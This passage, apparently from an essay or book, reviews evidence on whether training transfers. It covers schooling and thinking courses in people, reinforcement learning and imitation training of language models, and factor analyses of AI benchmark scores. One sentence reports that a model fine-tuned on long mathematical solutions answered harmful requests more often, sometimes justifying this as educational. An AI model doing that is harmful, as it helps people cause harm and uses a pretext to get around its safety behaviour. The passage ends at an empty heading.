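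This is good evidence against a single effect on everything, but it isn't decisive, because these people were not randomly assigned more or less education and the models differed only modestly in fit. The question may also be misleading. If the general factor is only an index, like the cost of living, schooling can raise it only by raising particular abilities. An improvement in seven tests out of ten is also fairly broad.

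*The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (2015), a Swedish study by Carlsson, Dahl and colleagues, comes closer to a real experiment. Young men took the army's tests on more or less random dates, so some had spent more days at school than others of the same age. Ten more days of school raised scores on tests of synonyms and technical understanding by about 1% of a standard deviation, but had no effect on those of logic and spatial reasoning. At that rate, a 180-day school year would raise scores on the first two tests by nearly three IQ points.

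Good schools may also improve knowledge more than reasoning. *Cognitive Skills, Student Achievement Tests, and Schools* (2014), by Amy Finn and colleagues, studied nearly 1,400 pupils in Boston. Some schools raised marks in state examinations much more than others, but the schools hardly differed in their effect on pupils' working memory, processing speed and reasoning about new problems. The same was true of popular schools that chose their pupils by lottery.

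These three studies do not rule out effects on reasoning in younger children. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests how such effects could arise. Schools mainly teach particular knowledge and skills, but these can give pupils better strategies for remembering and reasoning. Lessons may also require more remembering and reasoning than a job or unemployment would. In the birthday cut-off studies, scores did rise on tests of things schools don't directly teach. The Swedish men were about eighteen, and a few more weeks of school may have come too late to affect how they reasoned.

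Schooling seems to have lasting effects. In the studies with an earlier test, the estimated gain from an extra year of school fell from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at 83. The studies of changes in the law, which are better evidence of cause and effect, showed no significant decline, with an estimated gain of 2.4 points at 71. Nobody knows whether the large gains in the cut-off studies last, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no such study that tested the children again as adults.

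It is surprising that schooling still seems to raise scores at seventy, because the gains from special programmes for young children usually fade, as training gains can under the mutualism model. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that extra schooling may keep scores up by leading people into more demanding jobs. If so, part of the apparent effect of schooling at seventy comes from the fifty years of work that followed it.

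### Courses in thinking

Most schooling teaches particular subjects, but some courses try to teach thinking itself. McPeck considered such courses a mistake, while Ennis thought it an open question how often pupils would use what they learned outside them. Abrami, Bernard and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically*, pooled 341 results and found a modest average gain of 0.30 of a standard deviation on standardized tests of critical thinking.

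An earlier review by Abrami and colleagues, *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions* (2008), compared different kinds of course. Courses that immersed students in a subject without stating any principles of good thinking had almost no effect (0.09). Those that taught the principles separately and also applied them within a subject had the largest effect (0.94), though few studies had tried this. If McPeck were right that students can only learn to think within a subject, the immersion courses should have done much better. But the results don't fully support his critics either, since general lessons worked best when students also practised within a subject.

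A test of critical thinking resembles a course in critical thinking, so these gains may be near transfer. It would be more impressive if students used what they had learned outside a test. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) looked for this in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*. They telephoned students taking a statistics course and pretended to be conducting a survey about sport. One question was why baseball players who have an outstanding first season usually do worse in their second. A statistical answer is that an outstanding season is partly luck, which is unlikely to be repeated. Students gave more statistical answers at the end of the course than at the beginning, though not on every question.

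So at least some students can carry a standard of reasoning from an examination into ordinary conversation, though they may not do so for long. In *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning* (1991), Fong and Nisbett taught people a statistical principle with examples from one field, either sport or ability testing. Right afterwards, people applied it equally well in both fields. Two weeks later, they applied it less well in the field they had not studied, but still better than untrained people did.

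What people study for years also affects how they reason about everyday matters. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) gave American graduate students problems about ordinary life when they started their studies and again two years later. Psychology students became much better at noticing small samples and missing comparison groups. Medical students improved too, but chemistry students didn't. Chemists can usually ignore these flaws because one pure sample of a substance behaves like another, whereas psychologists and doctors constantly face them.

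These results support a moderate version of the skill view. People can learn reasoning skills that apply to sport, medicine and shopping. But psychologists and chemists become better at different things, so neither course seems to improve one general skill of thinking.

The most ambitious attempt to teach general thinking skills was a year-long course for seventh-grade pupils in Venezuela, described in *Teaching Thinking Skills* (Herrnstein, Nickerson and colleagues, 1986). It included lessons on reasoning, using language, solving problems and making decisions. Pupils who took the course improved more than pupils in similar classes, both on tests designed to match the course and, by a smaller margin, on general ability tests.

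### Narrow practice and broad schooling

Schooling raises intelligence test scores even though that isn't its main purpose, while brain training, which is designed to raise intelligence, doesn't. One reason for the difference is time. Twenty half-hour training sessions come to 10 hours, while a school year of 180 days with five hours of lessons comes to 900. If a year of school raises IQ by about 3.4 points, which is Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's average over all three designs, then 10 hours of school would raise it by less than 0.04. No experiment could detect so small a gain. So even if the n-back raised intelligence as much per hour as school does, the experiments would have found nothing.

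But practice time can't be the whole explanation. SF practised for more than 230 hours, about a quarter of a school year, and still could not remember more letters than before. Chess masters practise for many thousands of hours, yet their memory improves mainly for chess.

The other reason is that schoolwork is varied. SF repeated one task and found a clever trick for it, as people often do when they practise a single task. A ten-year-old may have to read a story, share out sweets equally, find a river on a map and explain why a plant died, all in one day, and no single trick works for all of these. She also learns a few skills that are useful almost everywhere, such as reading and arithmetic. An intelligence test is just as varied as schoolwork, and a year of school can slightly improve many of the skills it requires.

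We should expect this if Thorndike and Woodworth were right about common elements, and Thomson's model of the mind gives the same result. Suppose that an intelligence test depends equally on 100 small pieces of skill and knowledge. A memory game that greatly improves two of them will hardly change the total score. A year of school that slightly improves forty of them may raise it noticeably, even if every gain is specific and does not carry over to the other pieces.

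A defender of the activity view can accept all this and say that schools teach children to do many things intelligently, which don't add up to a single quality. She has more trouble with reading and statistical reasoning, which are useful in so many activities that it seems artificial to call them specific. The evidence fits the skill view if it claims, as Humphreys's definition suggests, that people become more intelligent by adding to a repertoire of skills, but counts against it if it claims that there is one central ability and that exercising it on anything will strengthen it. If that were true, practising Latin, chess and the n-back should have raised general intelligence.

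These studies don't settle whether practice can raise aptitude. Nearly all of them measured how well people did on a test, and very few measured how quickly people learned something new, although Thorndike and Woodworth had pointed out the difference in 1901. Researchers in the birthday cut-off studies could fairly easily have measured both, by asking ten-year-olds what words mean and also testing how quickly they picked up a small invented language.

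Zhang, Chopin and colleagues (2021) did measure learning in *Action Video Game Play Facilitates "Learning to Learn"*. Adults played either fast action games or slower games for several weeks, then learned new tasks involving vision and working memory. The action-game players learned the new tasks faster. A second experiment, with more people and a check on their expectations, gave the same result. This is better evidence for a trainable aptitude than any of the n-back experiments. But the action games and the new tasks both require people to pick out what matters on a screen and respond to it, and nobody has shown that the players would also be quicker to learn unrelated subjects such as Portuguese or tax law.

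## Whether training a language model in one domain improves it in others

Researchers can make copies of a language model, a computer program that produces text, train each copy differently and give them all the same tests. This is close to giving the same child two different educations. People in a training study may try harder on the tests because they expect to improve, but researchers don't have to worry about this with language models. However, they have much less control over what the model learned before the experiment began.

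### How a language model learns

A model does most of its learning in *pretraining*. Developers give it an enormous amount of text, including web pages and computer code, and it repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers that determine the model's output, so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Qwen models, which appear in most of the experiments below, learned from up to 36 trillion tokens. A model that has had only this training is a *base model*.

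Supervised fine-tuning trains a model by imitation. The model still predicts the next token, but it now trains on chosen examples, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems, often written by a stronger model. This makes the model more likely to write similar solutions.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model gets problems without worked solutions. It makes several attempts at each, perhaps sixteen, and a program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failed ones less likely. In the most common version, each attempt's score is compared only with the scores of other attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail.

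### Practising only mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a Qwen base model on about 47,000 mathematical problems. One copy imitated a larger Qwen model's solutions, and another learned by reinforcement from the correct answers. Some of their results, in percentages, were:

| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
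|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on all of Huan and colleagues' twelve tests, while the copy trained by imitation got worse on seven, including one of the mathematical ones. The imitation-trained copy seems to have picked up habits that didn't suit other tasks. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the model's preference for only 14 of the tokens it wrote, while imitation had changed it for 158, many of them words like "wait" and "alternatively".

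These gains may overstate how much the model learned. A base model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions, so it may fail a test because it doesn't give its answer in the required form. The model's planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 after it was trained to solve equations, but that training is unlikely to have taught it most of what it needed for planning. Part of the rise probably came from learning to finish with a clear answer.

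Imitation may also have produced poor results partly because training stopped too soon. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on about 20,000 long worked solutions in mathematics. After one pass through the solutions, they too found little or no improvement on many other tests. But they continued training for a total of eight passes. Several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then rose above the base model's. By the end, the programming score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and the graduate-level science score from 44.1% to 63.3%. The model also answered harmful requests more often, sometimes after justifying the answer as educational.

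Results for one model may not hold for another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on Huan and colleagues' problems. Reinforcement learning improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse. Training Gemma to imitate written solutions made it worse at everything tested outside mathematics, perhaps because the solutions came from a Qwen model and were less like what Gemma would have written.

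### Six domains and three games

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a Qwen base model in six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, reading tables, and simulation (working out what a piece of code does without running it). For each domain, they trained a separate copy on 3,000 problems until its scores levelled off, so that it had time to learn the form of the answers.

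The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it had practised something else. It improved much less at logic, simulation and tables unless it had practised them. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered the first three domains well, so practice of almost any kind could bring out what the model had learned. They inferred this rather than measuring it. Difficulty could also be part of the explanation, because even within mathematics and programming, scores on the hardest tests improved less with training in other domains than scores on the easy ones did.

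They also trained a model on a much larger mixture of all six domains and compared it with three models of the same size that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics or science. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house, the model trained on the mixture scored 39.4% and the others 1% or less. Training in one domain sometimes lowered scores in another. When the researchers kept mostly the harder mathematical problems, the model's score in a mathematics competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a basic programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

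Training a language model on games can improve it in other domains. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a trading game against themselves, so that the opponent improved as the model did. A small Qwen base model's average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no mathematics problems. Training on just the poker game raised the average to 43.4%. A copy trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7%.

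This looks like the far transfer that English schools failed to get from chess lessons. But the gains were much smaller for models that had already had further training after pretraining. A Llama model trained to follow instructions went from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model trained to imitate long solutions went from 60.4% to 61.8%. If games taught something quite new, these models should also have improved a lot. The small gains suggest that games work partly as other further training does, by getting a base model to use what it learned in pretraining. This can't be the whole explanation, because playing against random opponents gave no such benefit and playing against a fixed opponent helped less than self-play, although both also gave the model practice in answering.

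Later experiments with games and puzzles also found transfer. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a small Qwen base model on game positions whose possible moves a search program had ranked. The model then won 45% of games it had not practised, up from 15%, and its average on six mathematical tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. Ren and colleagues had models imitate long solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their larger Qwen model improved from 44.1% to 53.0% in science and from 37.5% to 43.8% in programming. It did better on the programming test than a copy that had imitated short solutions to varied mathematical problems. A weaker model gained much less and hardly improved even at mathematics.

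Transfer can also fail between tasks that seem almost the same. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained one copy of a very small Qwen model on physics problems written as code and another on physics problems written in ordinary language. The copy trained on code solved 59.5% of problems in code but only 28.0% of problems in ordinary language, compared with 47.5% for the copy trained on ordinary language.

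### Whether training creates an ability or draws it out

Reinforcement learning might enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Or it might only make the model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is

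$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a test has only two problems. The base model solves the first on 20% of its attempts and the second on 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model looks four times as good when each model gets one attempt, but if each gets a hundred, the base model will probably solve both problems and the trained model will still solve only one.

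Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematical test, a large base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. The trained models solved hardly any problems that their base models never solved. To check whether base models were just guessing, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers now practise it, does not give models new ways of reasoning. But a model that had imitated a stronger one solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had. So imitation, which transferred worse than reinforcement learning in Huan and colleagues' experiment, may be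 better at adding new abilities.

Whether a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts already has the ability depends partly on what we mean by "ability". Ryle would say that a soldier who hits the bull's-eye that rarely is lucky, not skilled. If a coach gets him to hit it nine times in ten, she has surely taught him to shoot, even though he had hit it before. Gains in reliability also compound over many steps. Someone who gets each step of a ten-step proof right 60% of the time will complete about one proof in 165, but at 95% she will complete about six in ten, though she may not have learned any new kind of step. If improvements like these count as "drawing out" an ability that was already there, so does much of what people ordinarily call learning a skill.

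Yue and colleagues also found that training can make some problems harder for a model to solve, but this doesn't always happen. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that their trained models stayed ahead of the base models on zebra puzzles even with many attempts. In competition mathematics, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version after 64 attempts, but the larger one never did. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually lowered the share of mathematical problems a model solved in 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the Qwen base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised this share from 34.0% to 51.0%.

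Even a rise like this doesn't prove that training gave the model a new strategy. Suppose that a base model uses the right strategy for a puzzle once in 5,000 attempts. It has only about an 18% chance of finding the solution in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the same strategy ten times as common, the chance rises to about 87%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mostly works this way, by making existing strategies more common. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from the base model with 16 from the trained model. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, but about an eighth of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16. Some of these strategies might be new, but one that the base model uses once in 100 attempts would be missing from 16 answers about 85% of the time.

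### Rewards for wrong answers

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that some Qwen models improved a great deal at mathematics even when the rewards were random or went to incorrect answers. Models can't learn which answers are correct from such rewards, so the training must have drawn out abilities they already had.

Wu and colleagues got the same result with Qwen on a well-known mathematical test, but not with a Llama model. They suspected that Qwen had seen the test in pretraining. When they gave a Qwen model the first 60% of each question, it completed 54.6% of them word for word, while the Llama model completed 3.8%. On a newer test, neither could complete any. Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen at these, beyond what the base model achieved in sixteen attempts. Random rewards didn't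 reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse.

So the original result is weak evidence about reasoning, since the rewards may have drawn out remembered answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces such gains to parts of the model that retrieve memorised answers. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. It studied this using training problems that its authors believe were not in Qwen's pretraining data. Both explanations could be partly right. Random rewards may also have less to draw out in arithmetic with long expressions, because the model has to get every step right.

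Training a model to imitate examples can also bring out abilities it already has. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which just ten worked examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. The model can hardly have learned mathematics from ten faulty examples, but it may have learned to write out its reasoning at length and already known how to do the mathematics.

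The evidence suggests that training after pretraining both improves how reliably a model uses its existing abilities and adds new ones. In mathematics, which was very common in the Qwen models' pretraining data, much of the gain is in reliability. Reinforcement learning seems to add more on puzzles that are rare in ordinary text, but researchers disagree about whether it adds strategies the base model would never have used. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which prolonged training reportedly produced strategies that base models did not produce even in a great many attempts. These strategies may be new, or the base models may use them too rarely for them to have appeared in those attempts.

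### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it. Suppose someone invents a rule for turning English words into nonsense words, shows a model five examples, and asks it to convert a sixth word. The model may get it right, even though none of the numbers set in training have changed. Pretraining slowly teaches a model to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, and this gives it a much quicker way to learn, similar to the one Harlow's monkeys acquired.

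Someone who sees general intelligence as an aptitude could say that pretraining makes a model more intelligent to the extent that it can learn new tasks from a few examples. If so, training can produce an aptitude as well as particular skills. But examples in a prompt may only show the model which of its existing abilities to use. Yue and colleagues note that base models often give badly formatted or senseless answers unless the prompt includes examples. A few solved problems may show such a model that it should solve the next one, without teaching it how.

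Recent results show that this kind of learning can be limited. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) gave models one solved example from a visual game before testing their reasoning about real scenes. Their accuracy fell by 1.34 points on average, although the effect varied by model and kind of reasoning. One example from such a different task is a hard test, and it might not have helped people either.

*TR-ICRL* (2026) put rewards in the prompt, so that a model could answer a question, see whether its answer had earned a reward, and try again. A Qwen model did best with real feedback, worse with deliberately misleading feedback, and worst with none. The proposed explanation for why misleading feedback helped is that the model is usually wrong on hard questions, so being told it is wrong is often accurate by accident and makes it think again. Part of the benefit of feedback in a prompt may therefore come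 from being told to reconsider rather than from learning about the task.

The experiments on mathematics, games and puzzles described above measured how well models did new tasks after training, as Thorndike and Woodworth had done with people, but none measured whether training made the models quicker to learn such tasks. Researchers could measure this with the invented-language test, by comparing how many example sentences a model needs before and after it practises mathematics.

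### Far transfer or many narrow skills

The results from games and Countdown look most like far transfer. Poker and geometry share little subject matter, but they may share methods. Liu and colleagues used another language model to look for such methods. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematical solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, as one would expect if a method carries over only where it is useful. Thorndike and Woodworth would count shared methods as common elements, which would make the transfer far in subject matter but fairly near in method.

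The results for logic puzzles and tables look more like a model learning many narrow skills together. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of all six domains did about as well in each as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Such a model would look generally capable on a test covering the six domains, even if it had learned six separate skills. The failure to carry physics over from code to ordinary language also suggests that the skills are narrow.

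If a model starts to consider cases one by one in mathematics after playing poker, it may have carried the method over from poker. Or it may have learned the method separately for each subject in pretraining, and poker may have made it more likely to use all of these separate skills. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the pretraining text is so large that it probably contains many examples of people considering cases one by one in mathematics, law, medicine and games. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for seventy years would read about three billion words. Thirty-six trillion tokens of pretraining text is roughly nine thousand times as much.

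More practice data causes the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that training by imitation can transfer just as well as reinforcement learning does if the examples cover enough of the rarer problem-solving methods. A model trained on more examples may therefore seem to generalize better because fewer of the test problems require a method it hasn't seen.

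Wide coverage can't explain everything. Ren and colleagues trained two copies of a model for the same number of steps, one on 2,500 examples repeated eight times and the other on 20,000 examples seen once. The first scored 59.9% in science and the second 46.8%. If wide coverage were all that mattered, the second copy should have done better. Repeating a smaller set of long solutions seems to have taught the first copy a way of working that also helped in science, or brought out one it already had. To find out which, researchers would have to pretrain a model on text without that way of working, then test whether the model could learn it from mathematics and use it in science.

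## Whether scores across AI models point to one general capability

Researchers can compare the many models that already exist instead of training new ones. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculate how strongly the columns correlate, much as Spearman did with schoolboys' marks. If the models that do best at mathematics also tend to do best at programming and summarising, a single score per model might capture most of the information in the table.

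AI models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of .73 between twelve tests across 591 language models. In Zhu's own sample of newer models, the average was .79, and every pair of benchmarks correlated positively.

### One number for each model

Most such tables have many gaps. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills only about a fifth of the table. Averaging each model's scores would be misleading, because a weak model that took only easy tests could look better than a strong one that took only hard tests. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time, using the equation

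$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, measured on the same scale. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model's predicted score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. It is steep if the questions are about equally hard, since a model that can answer one can answer most of the others, and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

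A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the recorded scores. Scores from models that took both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so the program can also compare models that took only one of them.

Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the predictions, so Ho and colleagues had to fix the scale somewhere. They gave WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at a high setting for reasoning, has 2.65. Their predicted scores on WinoGrande are

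$$\text{GPT-4: } \sigma(1.60) \approx 83\% \qquad\qquad \text{GPT-5: } \sigma(2.65) \approx 93\%$$

Now suppose that a harder benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4. The predictions are

$$\text{GPT-4: } \sigma\big(4 \times (1.60 - 2.5)\big) \approx 3\% \qquad\qquad \text{GPT-5: } \sigma\big(4 \times (2.65 - 2.5)\big) \approx 65\%$$

The same difference in capability is worth about 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and 62 on the harder benchmark.

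Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks. It also publishes indices for particular fields. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematical benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160.

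The capability scores are better evidence of which model is more capable than of how much more capable it is. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4.5 is 0.49 above GPT-4, and GPT-5 is 0.56 above GPT-4.5, so the two steps look about equal. If we replaced every capability $C$ with $e^C$ and redrew the curves to match, the predicted benchmark scores would stay the same, but the later step would be about twice as large as the earlier one. Epoch AI's claim that a gain of ten points should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale therefore depends on the choice of curve.

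### What one number predicts and what it misses

Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability number, which accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. But they estimated capability from those same scores, so it is more informative to test whether it predicts something else.

Ho and colleagues compared the models' combined capability scores with their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take people. The combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. This result favors the combined score, but both the score and the time horizon have risen steadily over the years, so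 a model's release date might also predict its time horizon well.

On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looks for a pattern in the differences between models that a single score doesn't capture. Burnham used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then further sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that capture the most of what remains. The largest component captured about half the variation. All its weights were positive, so a model scored highly on it by doing well across the benchmarks.

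The next component, which Burnham named "Claudiness", had positive weights for benchmarks that require a model to carry out long tasks on a computer. It had negative weights for tests of video understanding and visual physics, and for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

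This component was barely larger than random data would produce, and Burnham had filled in missing scores by looking at similar models, which may have affected the pattern. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may not follow it. But the pattern fits what people generally believed about Anthropic's priorities at the time, and Ho and colleagues found a similar one in their failed predictions, though they used nearly the same data.

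### One factor or eight

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks, ranging from classifying film reviews to answering graduate-level science questions, and found eight factors. They named each factor based on the tasks with the highest loadings, such as "general language understanding" and "long-document comprehension". Ilić and Gignac had found one general factor, and Burnell and colleagues three among 29 models. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to poor sampling, since psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most human abilities and AI may need different tests.

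The number and size of the factors also depend on how researchers choose to describe the correlations. Suppose that two verbal tests and two mathematical tests all have correlations of .80 within each pair and .48 between pairs. Here are two descriptions of these correlations, each with two unrelated factors:

| Loadings | General ability | Leaning towards words | Verbal ability | Mathematical ability |
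|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each verbal test** | .80 | .40 | .85 | .28 |
| **Each mathematical test** | .80 | −.40 | .28 | .85 |
| **Share of common variation** | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

To get the correlation between two tests, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results. For a verbal and a mathematical test, the description on the left gives .64 − .16 = .48, and the one on the right gives .24 + .24 = .48. The two descriptions fit equally well, so correlations can't show which is right, even though the left-hand one has a dominant general factor and the right-hand one has two equally important abilities.

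Maimon and colleagues assume that their factors are unrelated, and they favour descriptions in which each factor loads heavily on a few tasks. These choices tend to split a general factor into several narrower ones, so finding eight factors is weak evidence against a general capability. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number. Some of the factors are also weak. The task that loads highest on "social and ethical judgment" has a loading of .38, so the factor accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores on that task.

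The factors are still useful for predicting scores. Maimon and colleagues left out each of 20 models in turn and estimated its results on all 44 tasks from its results on 12. The estimates were poor for only one model. The researchers also found two models with almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but quite different strengths. However, for the 13 models with Arena ratings, a plain average of the task scores matched the order of the ratings better (a correlation of about .86) than the average of the eight factor scores did (.73). The eight scores seem more helpful for choosing a model for a particular kind of work than for finding out which model people like best.

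### Model size and release date

A general factor might reflect something other than a general ability. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that it mostly reflects a model's size. He analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. Model size, measured by the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), accounted for 47% of the variation in this factor.

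In Kearns's own "structured capabilities model", an AI model's size influences several capabilities. These capabilities and task-specific errors determine the scores through an S-shaped curve, as in the Epoch index. When Kearns fitted this model, he found three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. He interprets them as simple counting and parsing, reasoning and intuition about meaning, and keeping track of many steps.

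But the S-shaped curve, rather than size, may have broken up the dominant factor. When Kearns kept the curve but left out size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Size also doesn't explain most of the agreement between tasks. When he removed its estimated effect from each task's scores, the average correlation fell from .64 to .48, which is still substantial.

Kearns also tested whether the capabilities he identified predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. They predicted scores better than principal components did on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was well within what chance could produce.

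General ability could be real even if model size explained the whole factor. Suppose children aged five to fifteen took tests in arithmetic, vocabulary and drawing. Their scores would correlate strongly, mainly because older children do better at all three. The fifteen-year-olds are more capable than the five-year-olds, even though age itself isn't an ability. But the scores wouldn't necessarily correlate as strongly among children of the same age. Spearman corrected his schoolboys' school rankings for age, and Kearns's correction for model size serves a similar purpose.

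Developers mostly don't publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. He used 96 entries from a July 2026 public leaderboard that had scores on all twelve of his benchmarks. Some entries were the same model set to reason for different lengths of time. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The sample was too small to measure this change precisely, and plausible values ranged from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33.

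As Zhu points out, the trend over time includes real progress. An analysis of whether AI has improved since 2023 should therefore keep it. But the trend doesn't help someone choose between two models released in the same month, and benchmarks may rank those two less consistently than the overall correlations suggest.

### A structural test and a predictive test

Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require a model to use software tools. He tested in two ways whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything a general score misses.

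For the structural test, he adjusted for release date and then checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They didn't; by the rule he had chosen in advance, the data supported only one factor.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Their simple average accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors calculated from the same benchmarks accounted for 80.8%. The improvement is small, but its uncertainty interval excluded zero, so the benchmarks contain some information that a single number doesn't capture.

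Using three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks by about as much, so this information isn't specifically economic. The result also depended on the prediction method. The simple average did better than the three factors when the method was based on decision trees, though such methods were less accurate overall.

The two tests can disagree without either being wrong. A factor passes the structural test only if it captures more variation than we would expect in random data with the same number of models and benchmarks, which is a demanding standard with only 96 entries. A factor too small to pass can still improve predictions a little. Zhu's results are therefore what we would expect if the models differed mainly in one way and slightly in several others.

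### Why AI models are an awkward sample

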